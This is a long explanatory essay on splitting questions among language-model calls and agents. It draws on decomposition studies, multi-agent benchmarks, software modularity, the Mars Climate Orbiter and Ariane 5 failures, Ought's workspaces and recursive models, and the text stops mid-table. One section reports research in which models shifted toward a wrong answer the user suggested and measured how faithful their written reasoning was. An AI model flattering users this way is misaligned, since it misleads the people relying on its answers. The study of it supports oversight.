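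Successive prompting alternates between a model call that writes the next simple question, given the original question and the answers so far, and a call that answers it. Decomposed prompting sends each step of a plan to a handler, which is either a specialised prompt or an ordinary program. To find the initials of "Ada Lovelace", one handler splits the name into words, another takes the first letter of each, and a third joins the letters. Skeleton-of-thought, from 2023, first writes a short outline of the answer and then expands all the points at the same time. This suits a list of tips better than a calculation, where each step needs the result of the one before.

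| Method | Does the step that answers a subquestion see the root question? | Which other answers does it see? |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | Yes | All earlier ones |
| Self-ask | Yes, unless a search engine answers | All earlier ones, unless a search engine answers |
| Successive prompting | No | Only what the subquestion repeats |
| Decomposed prompting | No | Those it receives as input |
| Skeleton-of-thought | Yes, with the outline | None |

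The table shows that giving a node the root question and giving it the other answers are separate choices. Skeleton-of-thought runs its nodes in parallel but gives each one the root question. Successive prompting answers each subquestion in isolation, even though it asks them in sequence.

### What isolation cost and gained in 2023

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), almost all of them at Anthropic, measured how answering subquestions in isolation affected a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. Their paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four tests. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that require several facts or steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

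They compared three ways of reasoning. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context. In the second method, it writes and answers subquestions, also in one context. In the third, the model lists subquestions, and separate calls with isolated contexts answer the ones that don't refer to other answers. The model then fills in the references, revises the list and repeats the process until it has enough information. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers. For example, to find out whether The Shins or Paramore formed first, one call gives 1996 for The Shins, another gives 2004 for Paramore, and the final call compares the dates.

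As a baseline, the model saw worked examples and then answered directly, without reasoning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
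| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Writing subquestions barely changed accuracy when the model kept everything in one context, but answering them in isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. On OpenBookQA, isolation did worse than answering the question directly. That gap is only seven questions out of 300, so it may be chance, but the other two methods did better than direct answers on all four tests.

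The researchers then tested how easily irrelevant hints influenced the model. In one test, the correct option in every worked example was "A". In another, the user said that they thought a particular wrong option was correct. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Hint | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
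| "A" is correct in every example | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Average | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Isolation helped mostly in the test that included the user's suggestion. The 2.1-point gain in the other test is probably noise. Using subquestions did not by itself protect the model from the suggestion, since the model did worst when it wrote and answered them in the same context as the suggestion.

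Isolation has both effects because the model answers each subquestion without seeing the original question. A prompt that contains only "When was the band The Shins formed?" doesn't include the user's preferred answer, so the user's opinion can't influence the date. But it also leaves out any part of the original question that might have helped. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, and sometimes repeated them unchanged when it got no answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had already revised their prompts to reduce such failures, so the loss of accuracy might otherwise have been larger. The calls that write the subquestions and combine the answers still receive the original question, which probably explains why the user's suggestion lowered accuracy by 9.2 points even with isolation.

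Whether isolation is worthwhile depends partly on how often users suggest wrong answers. Suppose a share p of users do and the rest suggest nothing. On these figures, chain of thought would score about 86.0 − 21.3p and isolation about 81.8 − 9.2p, so isolation would do better once p exceeded about 35%. That is a high rate for ordinary users, though an overseer might still choose isolation at lower rates for other reasons.

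One such reason is that isolated reasoning seems to give a better account of how the model reached its answer. When the researchers put a mistake into one step and let the model continue, its final answer changed in 9.6% of cases with chain of thought, 28.7% with subquestions in one context and 33.6% with isolation. They also cut the reasoning short to measure how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer, with higher scores meaning that it relied on more of the reasoning. Chain of thought scored 10.8, subquestions in one context 11.7 and isolation 20.5. Most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes therefore comes from the question-and-answer format, while isolation accounts for most of the increase in sensitivity to missing steps. Both increases are good signs for an overseer because the written steps matter to the result, but they also mean that a genuine mistake in a step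 is more likely to reach the final answer.

The experiment doesn't show which part of isolation matters. The isolated calls lacked the root question and any answers their subquestions didn't refer to. The isolated method also planned its list of subquestions at the start, while the one-context method could choose each subquestion after reading the previous answer. A fairer test would fix the subquestions and give each call the root question, the other answers, both or neither. The questions were short and mostly about public facts, so there was little case-specific context to lose. Isolation might do more harm on a question like the city council's, even with a current model.

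### One agent or several?

Later research compares whole agents, which can search, run programs and take many steps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six benchmarks, some of which they added in a 2026 revision. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents work without contact and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator divides the task and checks the results over several rounds. In the other two, the agents can talk to each other. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

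| Type of task | Single agent | Isolated agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent that did these steps in sequence often covered too little. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent made objects from materials, and each action changed what it could do next. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and finish in three turns. The teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, although these steps needed almost no work.

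Isolated agents also lost track of established facts more often than coordinated ones. Kim and colleagues report an omission rate of 24.1% for isolated agents, 11.2% for agents that debated each other and 8.3% for agents with a coordinator. But the rate for single agents ranged from 15.8% to 25.2%, so having all the facts in one context didn't ensure that an agent used them.

They also estimate that isolated agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures come from an analysis of the extra work in the agents' records, not from counting wrong answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, isolated agents failed 63% of the tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

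Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend not to help once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This is a rule of thumb at best. It matched most of the results on the software and command-line benchmarks, but these had only 20 tasks each, and the statistical effect behind the rule became uncertain once the researchers accounted for correlations between results from the same benchmark. It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal, because they say that teams and single agents had the same total number of tokens but elsewhere describe the teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many.

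Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set the same limit on reasoning tokens for both and gave them questions that require linking several facts, without tools. They also have a theoretical argument for a single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents in a team write from it. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

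where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the context they came from. Someone with the full context could always write the same messages and then do whatever the team would have done, so the best possible use of C is at least as accurate as the best possible use of M.

This applies to an ideal reader, but real models often overlook parts of a long context. It also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has. If three agents search three sets of company filings and a single agent has time to search only one, the team's messages contain information that isn't in the single agent's context.

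The results mostly agree with the argument. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
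| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, the single agent had almost no room to reason. At every higher limit, it had the best average, and it generally used fewer tokens than the teams. With 10,000 tokens, the teams that divided the question were still about three or four points behind. Debate and two other kinds of team (42.3% and 42.0%) had almost caught up. In all three, all or nearly all members either tried to answer the whole question or examined it from a particular angle. This suggests that splitting the question did more harm than using several agents.

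Working in sequence was only slightly better than working in parallel, and the advantage disappeared at the higher limits. This is surprising because half of the tests used questions that combine four facts, where one fact often determines what to look up next. In their error analysis, Tran and Kiela found that the sequential team tended to consider more people, places and things and to drift away from the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 of these four-fact questions. In 23 of them, the team reached the right answer in its reasoning but didn't return it. Only the team was right on 72 questions, often because the single agent explored too little.

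The single agent was ahead when the researchers replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, but the sequential team clearly beat it at 70%. Few real documents are that badly corrupted. The single agent stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is a more realistic problem.

Adding more agents doesn't remove the trade-off. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises with the number of agents and then falls, and that the best number depends on the task. These studies give little reason to split a question that fits comfortably in one context just to improve accuracy. Better reasons to split it are to save time, read more material or make the reasoning easier to check.

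### Threads that can read each other

In a newer approach, a single model divides the work into several pieces of text, or threads, that it writes at the same time. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a design in which the model decides during its reasoning when to start threads. No thread has access to another's text until the threads finish and rejoin the main thread.

*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design. Each thread can read everything the main thread wrote before the split, so it can know the root question and the reason for its subtask without a brief. When the threads finish, the main thread can read their full text, whereas context folding replaces a finished branch with a short summary. This avoids some of what is lost when agents communicate through briefs and reports, but two threads can still choose different charging methods. The main thread also has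 to reconcile the results and wait for the slowest thread, as *Second Thought* (2026) points out about parallel reasoning in general.

Other researchers let the threads read each other's output while writing. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) does this with several copies of the same model and compares it to people editing a shared online document. The paper reports that copies of QwQ-32B could divide up work and check each other's reasoning without extra training.

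Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, train models to write several streams at once, for example one for private reasoning and one for the reply to the user. If yₕ(t) is the token that stream h writes at step t, then

yₕ(t) depends on every stream's tokens before step t

In the bus example, a thread pricing equipment could read that another thread has just assumed depot charging, and use the same assumption. But neither thread can read what the other is writing at the same step. If both choose a charging method at step 50, they can still choose differently, and one will have to detect the conflict and revise its choice.

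It is uncertain how much models gain from reading each other's threads. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) reports that, after training, linked attempts at a problem were more accurate than independent ones. In *LaneRoPE* (2026), Cesa, Hehn and colleagues found smaller effects on four mathematics tests. Their method marks each token with its thread as well as its position, so the model can tell which thread each token came from. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each problem and took the most common one. The model scored 52.1% before training. After training, it scored 63.0% with four independent answers, 63.9% with answers linked in pairs and 64.1% with all four linked, so almost all of the improvement came from the training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse as they linked more answers, falling from 52.4% to 51.3%.

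Cesa and colleagues also tried the untrained Hogwild! method on both models, and it lowered their scores on all four tests. They don't conclude that the method is ineffective, because its developers used different models and a 4,096-token limit may have hurt its long answers.

In the LaneRoPE experiments, all the threads tried to solve the same problem, so the results are weak evidence about threads that answer different subquestions. Linking threads might help more in that case, because each would have information that the others lack. Linked threads would also be harder to check separately, since a judge who wanted to know why one thread assumed depot charging might have to read all the others.

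## What does software engineering teach about hidden dependencies?

Programmers have generally tried to divide a program so that each part relies on very little information about the rest, rather than keeping the parts consistent by giving each one access to all the others. They have more than fifty years of experience with this approach, including some expensive failures.

### Two ways to divide an indexing program

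Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, noted that the systems people cited as problem examples were often already divided into many parts. He suspected that programmers were dividing them in the wrong places. To show this, he compared two ways of dividing a small program that builds an index of titles. The program makes every "circular shift" of a title by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "electric bus prices" also becomes "bus prices electric" and "prices electric bus". It then lists all the shifts alphabetically, so that a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

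Programmers usually made each processing step a separate part, or module. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the shifts, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them, while a control module runs the others in order. The modules share tables in memory, so everyone who writes a module has to know how the tables work. For example, the program packs four characters into each unit of memory, and every module has to allow for this.

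Parnas instead began with a list of decisions that were difficult or likely to change. He gave each decision to one module, which hides it from the others, and called this information hiding. In his version, only one module knows how the program stores the lines. When another module needs the third character of the second word in line 5, it asks for CHAR(5, 2, 3). He then listed five likely changes and worked out which modules each would affect:

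| Change | Modules affected when divided by step | Modules affected when divided by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Pack the characters differently | All | Line storage |
| Write out the shifts in full instead of indexing them | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sort entries only when needed | Sorting, output | Sorting |

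Both versions work, and the finished programs could even be identical. The versions differ in how much each programmer has to know. When programmers divide the work by step, they have to design the shared tables together, and Parnas thought that nobody could understand the output module without knowing something about the earlier ones.

Parnas's comparison is an argument, not an experiment. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas chose the list of changes and the modules that hide them. He also found a mistake in his own design. He had specified an order for the shifts that the other modules didn't need, which ruled out a version that produces the shifts already sorted.

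### One branch for the charging decision

The council's subquestions about buses, equipment and building work follow the headings of a budget. The charging method affects all three, just as the storage format affects every module in the usual version of the index program. Under Parnas's rule, a single branch would handle the charging method. It would receive the bus routes, the grid operator's letter and the chargers' data sheet, and the other branches would get only what they need from it. The branch pricing vehicles would get the required battery size, and the branch pricing equipment would get the number and type of chargers to buy.

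The batteries and the chargers could then no longer depend on different charging methods. The letter and the data sheet would also go to the same branch, so whoever works on it would be more likely to notice that the chargers need more power than the connection can carry.

But hiding a decision achieves less here than it does in Parnas's program. CHAR returns the same character however the program stores the lines, so the other modules can ignore the storage format. The charging method, however, affects the other branches' answers. If the charging branch switches from depot to roadside charging, the buses need smaller batteries, and another branch has to price them again. The branches will agree with each other, but they will still depend on each other's answers.

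The charging and vehicle branches also form a loop. The charging branch needs the price of the buses to choose the cheapest method, and the vehicle branch needs the battery size to price the buses. Parnas preferred to arrange modules in levels so that lower ones never use higher ones, but he noted that hiding decisions doesn't guarantee this. The parent can break the loop by asking for prices under each workable method and making the final choice itself.

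### Contracts between parts

If a module hides how it works, its users need to know what they can rely on. An interface contract states what the module may assume and what it must deliver. Bertrand Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* recommends building software from components with carefully designed contracts to reduce bugs. *Design by Contract*, Venners's interview with Meyer, quotes his view that good components are not enough, because every interaction between two of them needs an "explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits".

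*ET*, a tutorial for Meyer's programming language Eiffel, compares such a contract to one for telephone service. The customer has to pay the bill, and the company has to provide the service only if the customer pays. A precondition is what the user of a part must ensure before making a request, and a postcondition is what the part must then deliver. An invariant is a condition that every operation must preserve. In a program that manages bank accounts, for example, an invariant might be that each balance equals the deposits minus the withdrawals.

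When one part passes its result to another, the postcondition Q of the first should guarantee the precondition P of the second:

Q ⇒ P

A contract for the subquestion about the cost of the vehicles might look like this:

| Type of condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition (what the parent supplies) | A list of the 100 buses to replace, the minimum battery size for each, and the 2032 deadline |
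| Postcondition (what the helper returns) | The lowest and highest total price for those 100 buses with those batteries, the sources, and any further assumptions |
| Invariant (what holds in every branch) | "The buses" means the 100 on the list, all costs are in today's money, and the plan uses a single charging method |

This contract removes the ambiguity about the private company's 30 buses. If the battery sizes are missing, the helper has to ask for them instead of guessing. The parent can also check the answer more easily because the contract specifies its form. After the programming relay, the project's leader at Ought similarly recommended deciding first what each subtask must return.

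However, the contract includes the battery size only because its author already knew that the size depends on the charging method. An author who didn't know this could write an equally neat contract without it. Requiring the helper to list further assumptions protects only against those it realises it is making.

### Dependencies that no contract mentions

Programmers call a hidden dependency between two parts of a program hidden coupling. Suppose one part prints invoices, another prints receipts, and each contains the tax rate. Neither refers to the other, but when the rate changes, somebody has to update both. If they forget one, both parts will still run, but the invoices and receipts will show different rates. Similarly, in the council's tree, the answers in the vehicles and equipment branches might both depend on the buses running 16 hours a day. If the council extends the timetable,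 both answers need to change.

Coupling also arises when people rely on behavior that no contract guarantees. Suppose a function returns a list of bus models and happens to put the cheapest first. A programmer who notices this might write code that just takes the first item. If the function's author later sorts the list by name, that code will choose the wrong bus, even though the author hasn't broken the contract. Parnas's users could likewise have come to rely on the order of the shifts, even if he had never promised it. A parent might get used to prices that include tax, then add up the wrong total when a different helper leaves the tax out.

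A contract can't list a dependency its author hasn't noticed. Programmers can sometimes find these dependencies in a program's history, because parts that people repeatedly change together are probably connected. A tree of subquestions just built for a new question has no such history.

### Mars Climate Orbiter and Ariane 5

In September 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft because of an error at an interface that had a correct written specification. Mars Climate Orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to remove momentum that built up in its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. A program on the ground calculated these pushes for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators'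 software underestimated each push by that factor. The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its first closest approach. NASA later estimated the actual height at 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres that the spacecraft could survive.

The navigators saw signs of a problem within a week of starting to use the files in April, but it was hard to identify because they could directly measure the spacecraft's motion only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mainly at right angles to that line. The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

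Another decision made the error worse. The spacecraft had a lopsided solar panel, so pressure from sunlight caused momentum to build up. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by turning the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, but later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the unit error affected every firing. The engineers' decision resembles the choice of a charging method in the bus example.

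Ariane 5 failed because its designers reused a part that had worked on an earlier rocket. On its first flight, in June 1996, the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced this to the system that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, whose software came from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. If v is this value, the software had the precondition

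v ≤ 32,767

Ariane 4's flight path kept v below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so v exceeded the limit. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup used the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

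The calculation helped to align the system before launch and wasn't needed during the flight. Ariane 4 kept it running for a short time after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its designers kept the function to make the two systems as similar as possible.

When engineers designed the software, they identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three, including v, unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The code didn't include this justification, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find it among so many documents. The project's partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification, so the supplier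 wasn't required to test the system against it. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test would have revealed the problem.

An introduction to design by contract on Eiffel's website presents Ariane 5 as a warning about what can happen without it. A written precondition would have given reviewers something definite to check, but somebody would still have had to compare it with the new flight path, which wasn't in the specification. Mars Climate Orbiter had a written requirement, but it made no difference because nobody made sure the program met it.

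### Programming in fifteen-minute tasks

People may still be able to work separately on parts of a program despite these failures. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 programmers spend up to 205 minutes on the software for an online shop. Half worked alone with ordinary tools and could read all the existing code. The others formed two crowds of seven and worked on microtasks, small self-contained programming tasks. For each microtask, a programmer saw a single function and its description, and had 15 minutes to find a behaviour that nobody had implemented yet, write a test for it and implement it. Crowd members also reviewed each other's work.

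| | One programmer | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a first task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Required behaviours that worked at the end, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Working behaviours per person per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Code quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Aghayi and LaToza report that programmers working on microtasks completed their first task 3.7 times as fast, but that their individual productivity was lower by a factor of 1.3. They also report that the crowds progressed 5.76 times as fast as one programmer, although the averages in the paper's table give about 5.6. The difference in code quality was not statistically significant.

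Microtask workers started faster partly because their tasks were smaller. The first microtask took an average of seven lines of code, compared with 51 for the first ordinary task. The gap was smaller for the time to write a first line of code, at 39 minutes against 52. The results for speed and quality are also uncertain because the experiment had only two crowds. The researchers compared each crowd with one person, so the experiment doesn't show whether seven people would do better with microtasks or as an ordinary team. In a longer project, the time individuals spend getting started would matter less.

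The researchers also prepared much of the work beforehand. Both groups received descriptions of nine operations, with details such as how to handle specific errors. Only the crowds received each function's signature, which gives its name, inputs and return value. The crowds also had a ready-made programming environment. Both groups had the same functions for using the database, but only the individuals could see how those functions worked. The individuals also spent time reading about the underlying system, although they didn't need to.

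In effect, the crowds received interface contracts, whereas the agents in CooperBench had to work out how their features would fit together. Aghayi and LaToza didn't measure how long the preparation took. They mention an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing the work, and six people then programmed for four weeks. That is one person-week of preparation for every six of programming, though the preparation included designing the program.

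The crowds also revised a lot of code. Reviewers rejected 89 of the 224 contributions they checked, and only 54% of the code crowd members submitted remained at the end of the session. So the program could improve even when a contribution was wrong, because somebody else could replace it.

### Contract-first decomposition

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents that assign tasks to people or other agents. In contract-first decomposition, an agent may delegate a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the agent splits the task further until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

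For example, an answer to "Which manufacturer would be best for the city?" would be hard to verify. The parent could instead ask which manufacturers sell a bus with the required battery, what each one charges and how many buses each delivered last year. Somebody could check these answers against published documents.

The contract would pair each requirement with a way to verify it, and set penalties for failing to meet it. It would also protect whoever does the work, with compensation if the task is cancelled and a way to renegotiate if something unexpected happens. Renegotiation could be especially useful for hidden dependencies. A helper that learns that the battery size depends on the charging method could ask the parent to change the contract instead of making its own assumption. All this takes effort, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping it for short, unimportant tasks whose outcome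 is fairly certain.

They propose this but don't test it. Muku's small experiment with coding agents offers some support for stating shared requirements in advance, but it didn't test penalties, renegotiation or splitting a task until each part can be verified.

The rule for when to stop splitting is also applied to each part separately, so it wouldn't keep the grid operator's letter and the data sheet together. Further splitting can make each part easier to check, but it can also separate more of the facts that need to be compared. The combined answer therefore needs a contract too, requiring that the total cost be at most 60 million and that the chargers use no more power than the connection can carry. The parent can easily write the first condition, because the council has stated it, but might not think of the second.

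Some questions also remain subjective no matter how many times the parent splits them. No test can show whether quieter streets are worth a higher price. Tomašev and colleagues expect highly subjective tasks to need a person who can say what they value and give repeated feedback.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Software tools can detect some broken contracts automatically. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, can reject a call to CHAR that gives two numbers instead of three. But if a parent's request for the price of the buses omits the battery size, a helper can still produce a convincing answer. Another model could compare each brief with its contract, but it would make mistakes and couldn't check for conditions that the contract leaves out. Compilers miss some errors too. Most would accept a value in pound-seconds where the program needs newton-seconds,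 because they treat both as plain numbers.

A program is also easier to test than an answer to the council's question. After the Ariane 5 accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the flight. The council can't try out its plan before buying the buses. It could ask the same tree about a city that has already made the change, then compare the answer with what happened. This might reveal a general weakness in how the tree divides the question, but it could easily miss a problem specific to this city's depot.

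Programs also tend to go through many versions. Parnas understood the indexing problem well enough to list likely changes, but he still needed hindsight to find the flaw in his design. A parent often builds a tree of subquestions once, in ordinary language, before anyone knows which decisions the branches share.

Information hiding can also conflict with oversight. Parnas wanted modules to reveal as little as possible about how they work, but a judge may need to know why the charging branch chose the depot. The branch could keep a full record for the judge while sending the other branches only the battery sizes and the number of chargers.

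In other respects, a tree of questions is easier to correct than a spacecraft. A helper can question a strange instruction if the parent allows it, whereas Ariane 5's software had no way to investigate why a number was so high. A new tree may also take only minutes to build, so the parent could run a rough version first and ask every helper to list its assumptions and any missing information. If both the vehicle and the equipment helpers mention the charging method, the parent can make that decision a separate branch and run the tree again. This might double the work, and it would find only the dependencies that helpers notice.

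## Can pointers and shared workspaces restore the missing context?

The parent can let helpers look up missing information while they work, instead of rebuilding the tree when a helper finds a gap. Ought designed its tools around this idea. Each helper starts with a short question and some pointers to longer texts, and decides which pointers to open.

### How a workspace works

In Ought's 2018 design, each question has its own workspace, which holds the question, the worker's notes, and any subquestions with their answers. The worker can reply, add notes, ask a subquestion, or open a pointer. Every subquestion gets a new workspace and a different worker, who might have 15 minutes for it. Each workspace has a budget that its worker divides among the subquestions, which limits the size of the tree of questions. Workers learn about the rest of the problem only through the question they receive,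 the answers to their subquestions, and the pointers in both.

Ought added pointers because plain text limits what people can ask. A worker can't ask why a character in a novel crashed a car if the question has to include the whole novel. With pointers, the worker can ask "Why did the protagonist crash the car in [1]?", where [1] stands for the novel. Opening [1] might show only a list of chapters, each with its own pointer, so nobody has to read the whole book. A pointer can also stand for a question or an answer. For example, a worker can ask which approach to take to [1], receive the approach as [2], and then ask someone else to apply [2] to [1].

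In the bus example, suppose a node receives the question "Do the documents in [1] reveal any obstacle to the plan in [2]?" It might proceed as follows:

1. It opens [1] and finds a list that includes a letter from the grid operator [3], a data sheet for the chargers [4] and a plan of the depot [5].
2. It opens [3] and reads that the depot's connection can carry 4 megawatts.
3. It can't tell whether 4 megawatts is enough, so it opens [2] and learns that the city wants to run 100 electric buses.
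4. It asks a subquestion, "How much power does each charger in [4] draw?" A new helper opens [4] and answers 60 kilowatts.
5. It replies that the connection is too small if more than 66 buses charge at once.

The node found the obstacle after reading a list, a letter and one sentence about the plan, but only because it considered in step 3 whether 4 megawatts was enough.

### Patchwork and Mosaic

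Ought built several programs that work this way. An early one, adapted from Christiano's code, had the commands "ask", "reply", "view" and "reflect". "View" opens a pointer, and "reflect" creates a pointer to the worker's current workspace. With "reflect", a parent can use a single short reference to give a helper access to everything the parent has seen.

In 2018 Ought released Patchwork, an open-source command-line program for splitting up questions. Ought intended it as the foundation for a multi-user web app with some automation, and later wrote a successor called Affable in Haskell. Mosaic, a prototype of such a web app, also supported pointers.

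Ought planned to automate the work partly by saving what people did. If a workspace is identical to one that somebody has already handled, the program can repeat the earlier action. This works best for small, common steps, such as taking the first item from a list. Adding context to a workspace makes an exact match less likely, so earlier work becomes harder to reuse.

The evidence about pointers comes from theory and from later systems built with language models. Neither the programming relay nor the film-review experiment measured how much pointers help.

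### What pointers change in principle

Christiano distinguishes two kinds of HCH. In weak HCH, people exchange plain text, and each helper disappears after answering. In strong HCH, messages can contain pointers to other messages and to helpers, so a person can return to a helper who remembers the earlier exchange.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, compared the two in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He used categories from computer science that group problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input:

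- P contains problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n, such as n² or n³.
- EXP also contains problems that need exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ.
- R contains every problem that some program can solve in a finite number of steps, however many that is.

Hubinger assumes that a person can reliably solve any problem in P, but no harder ones. He argues that a tree of such people can solve every problem in EXP without pointers and every problem in R with them. The result without pointers comes from a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which strengthened his original one. The results are lower bounds, so they don't prove that a tree without pointers can't do better.

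In both proofs, the tree imitates a simple computer that reads and writes symbols in a long row of cells, one cell at a time. Without pointers, a node can ask "What was in cell j after step i?" and work out the answer from a few questions about step i − 1. Each question has to include i and j, which stay short even if the computation is very long (2¹⁰⁰, for example, has only 31 digits). But if the number of steps grows much faster than exponentially, the step numbers become too long to write down.

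With pointers, a node receives the computer's current state, the symbol in the current cell, and two pointers, one to all the cells on the left and one to all the cells on the right. It carries out one step and passes on the updated pointers. Its work doesn't depend on how many cells there are, because it never reads the other cells.

The assumptions are very generous. Hubinger lets the person consult a model during training, puts no limit on the model's computing power, and assumes training makes it perfect. The person doesn't need to be able to check the answer, which is guaranteed to be right only if the model is perfect. One reader of the post objected that we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, so a real model would never reach this ideal, and arguments about the ideal wouldn't show that the real one is safe. Another pointed out that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers,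 although that problem is in P. Hubinger replied that the proofs are something like analogies that help compare how powerful different proposals are.

They are a poor analogy for hidden dependencies because the imitated program determines which cell to read next, so no node has to identify a distant cell as relevant. Ought similarly said that its own design can run any algorithm, so if a tree can't solve a problem, it is because its workers can't find the right algorithm through short tasks. The council's tree could easily compare the grid connection with the chargers if somebody specified that comparison.

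### Language models that query their own input

Researchers have since tried several ways of controlling what a language model reads at each step. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes them with a function Π. If x is everything in the computation so far, Π(x) is the part the model reads. An ordinary model reads everything, so Π(x) = x. In the design the paper studies, a model can start a new call for a subproblem. Each call reads only its own text and returns only its answer to the call that started it.

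*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) claims that any computable problem can be split among isolated calls like these, and that doing so can exponentially reduce the context needed. As with Hubinger's proofs, the result shows that a suitable split exists, but not that a model would find it.

With pointers, the model can choose what to add to Π(x). Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model do this with its own input. They store the input as a variable in a programming environment and tell the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access the rest. The model writes short programs that search the text, print parts of it, or send parts to helper calls with a question. The programs can store the helpers' answers in other variables, and the model sees only the beginning of anything the programs print.

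The programs can also call helpers in a loop, so a few lines of code can send every page, or every pair of pages, to a helper. In many agent systems, the main agent instead has to write out every subtask in words.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the helpers. One test asked about large collections of code, and another required finding an answer among 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model had to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it had to consider nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100:

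| Method | Code | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
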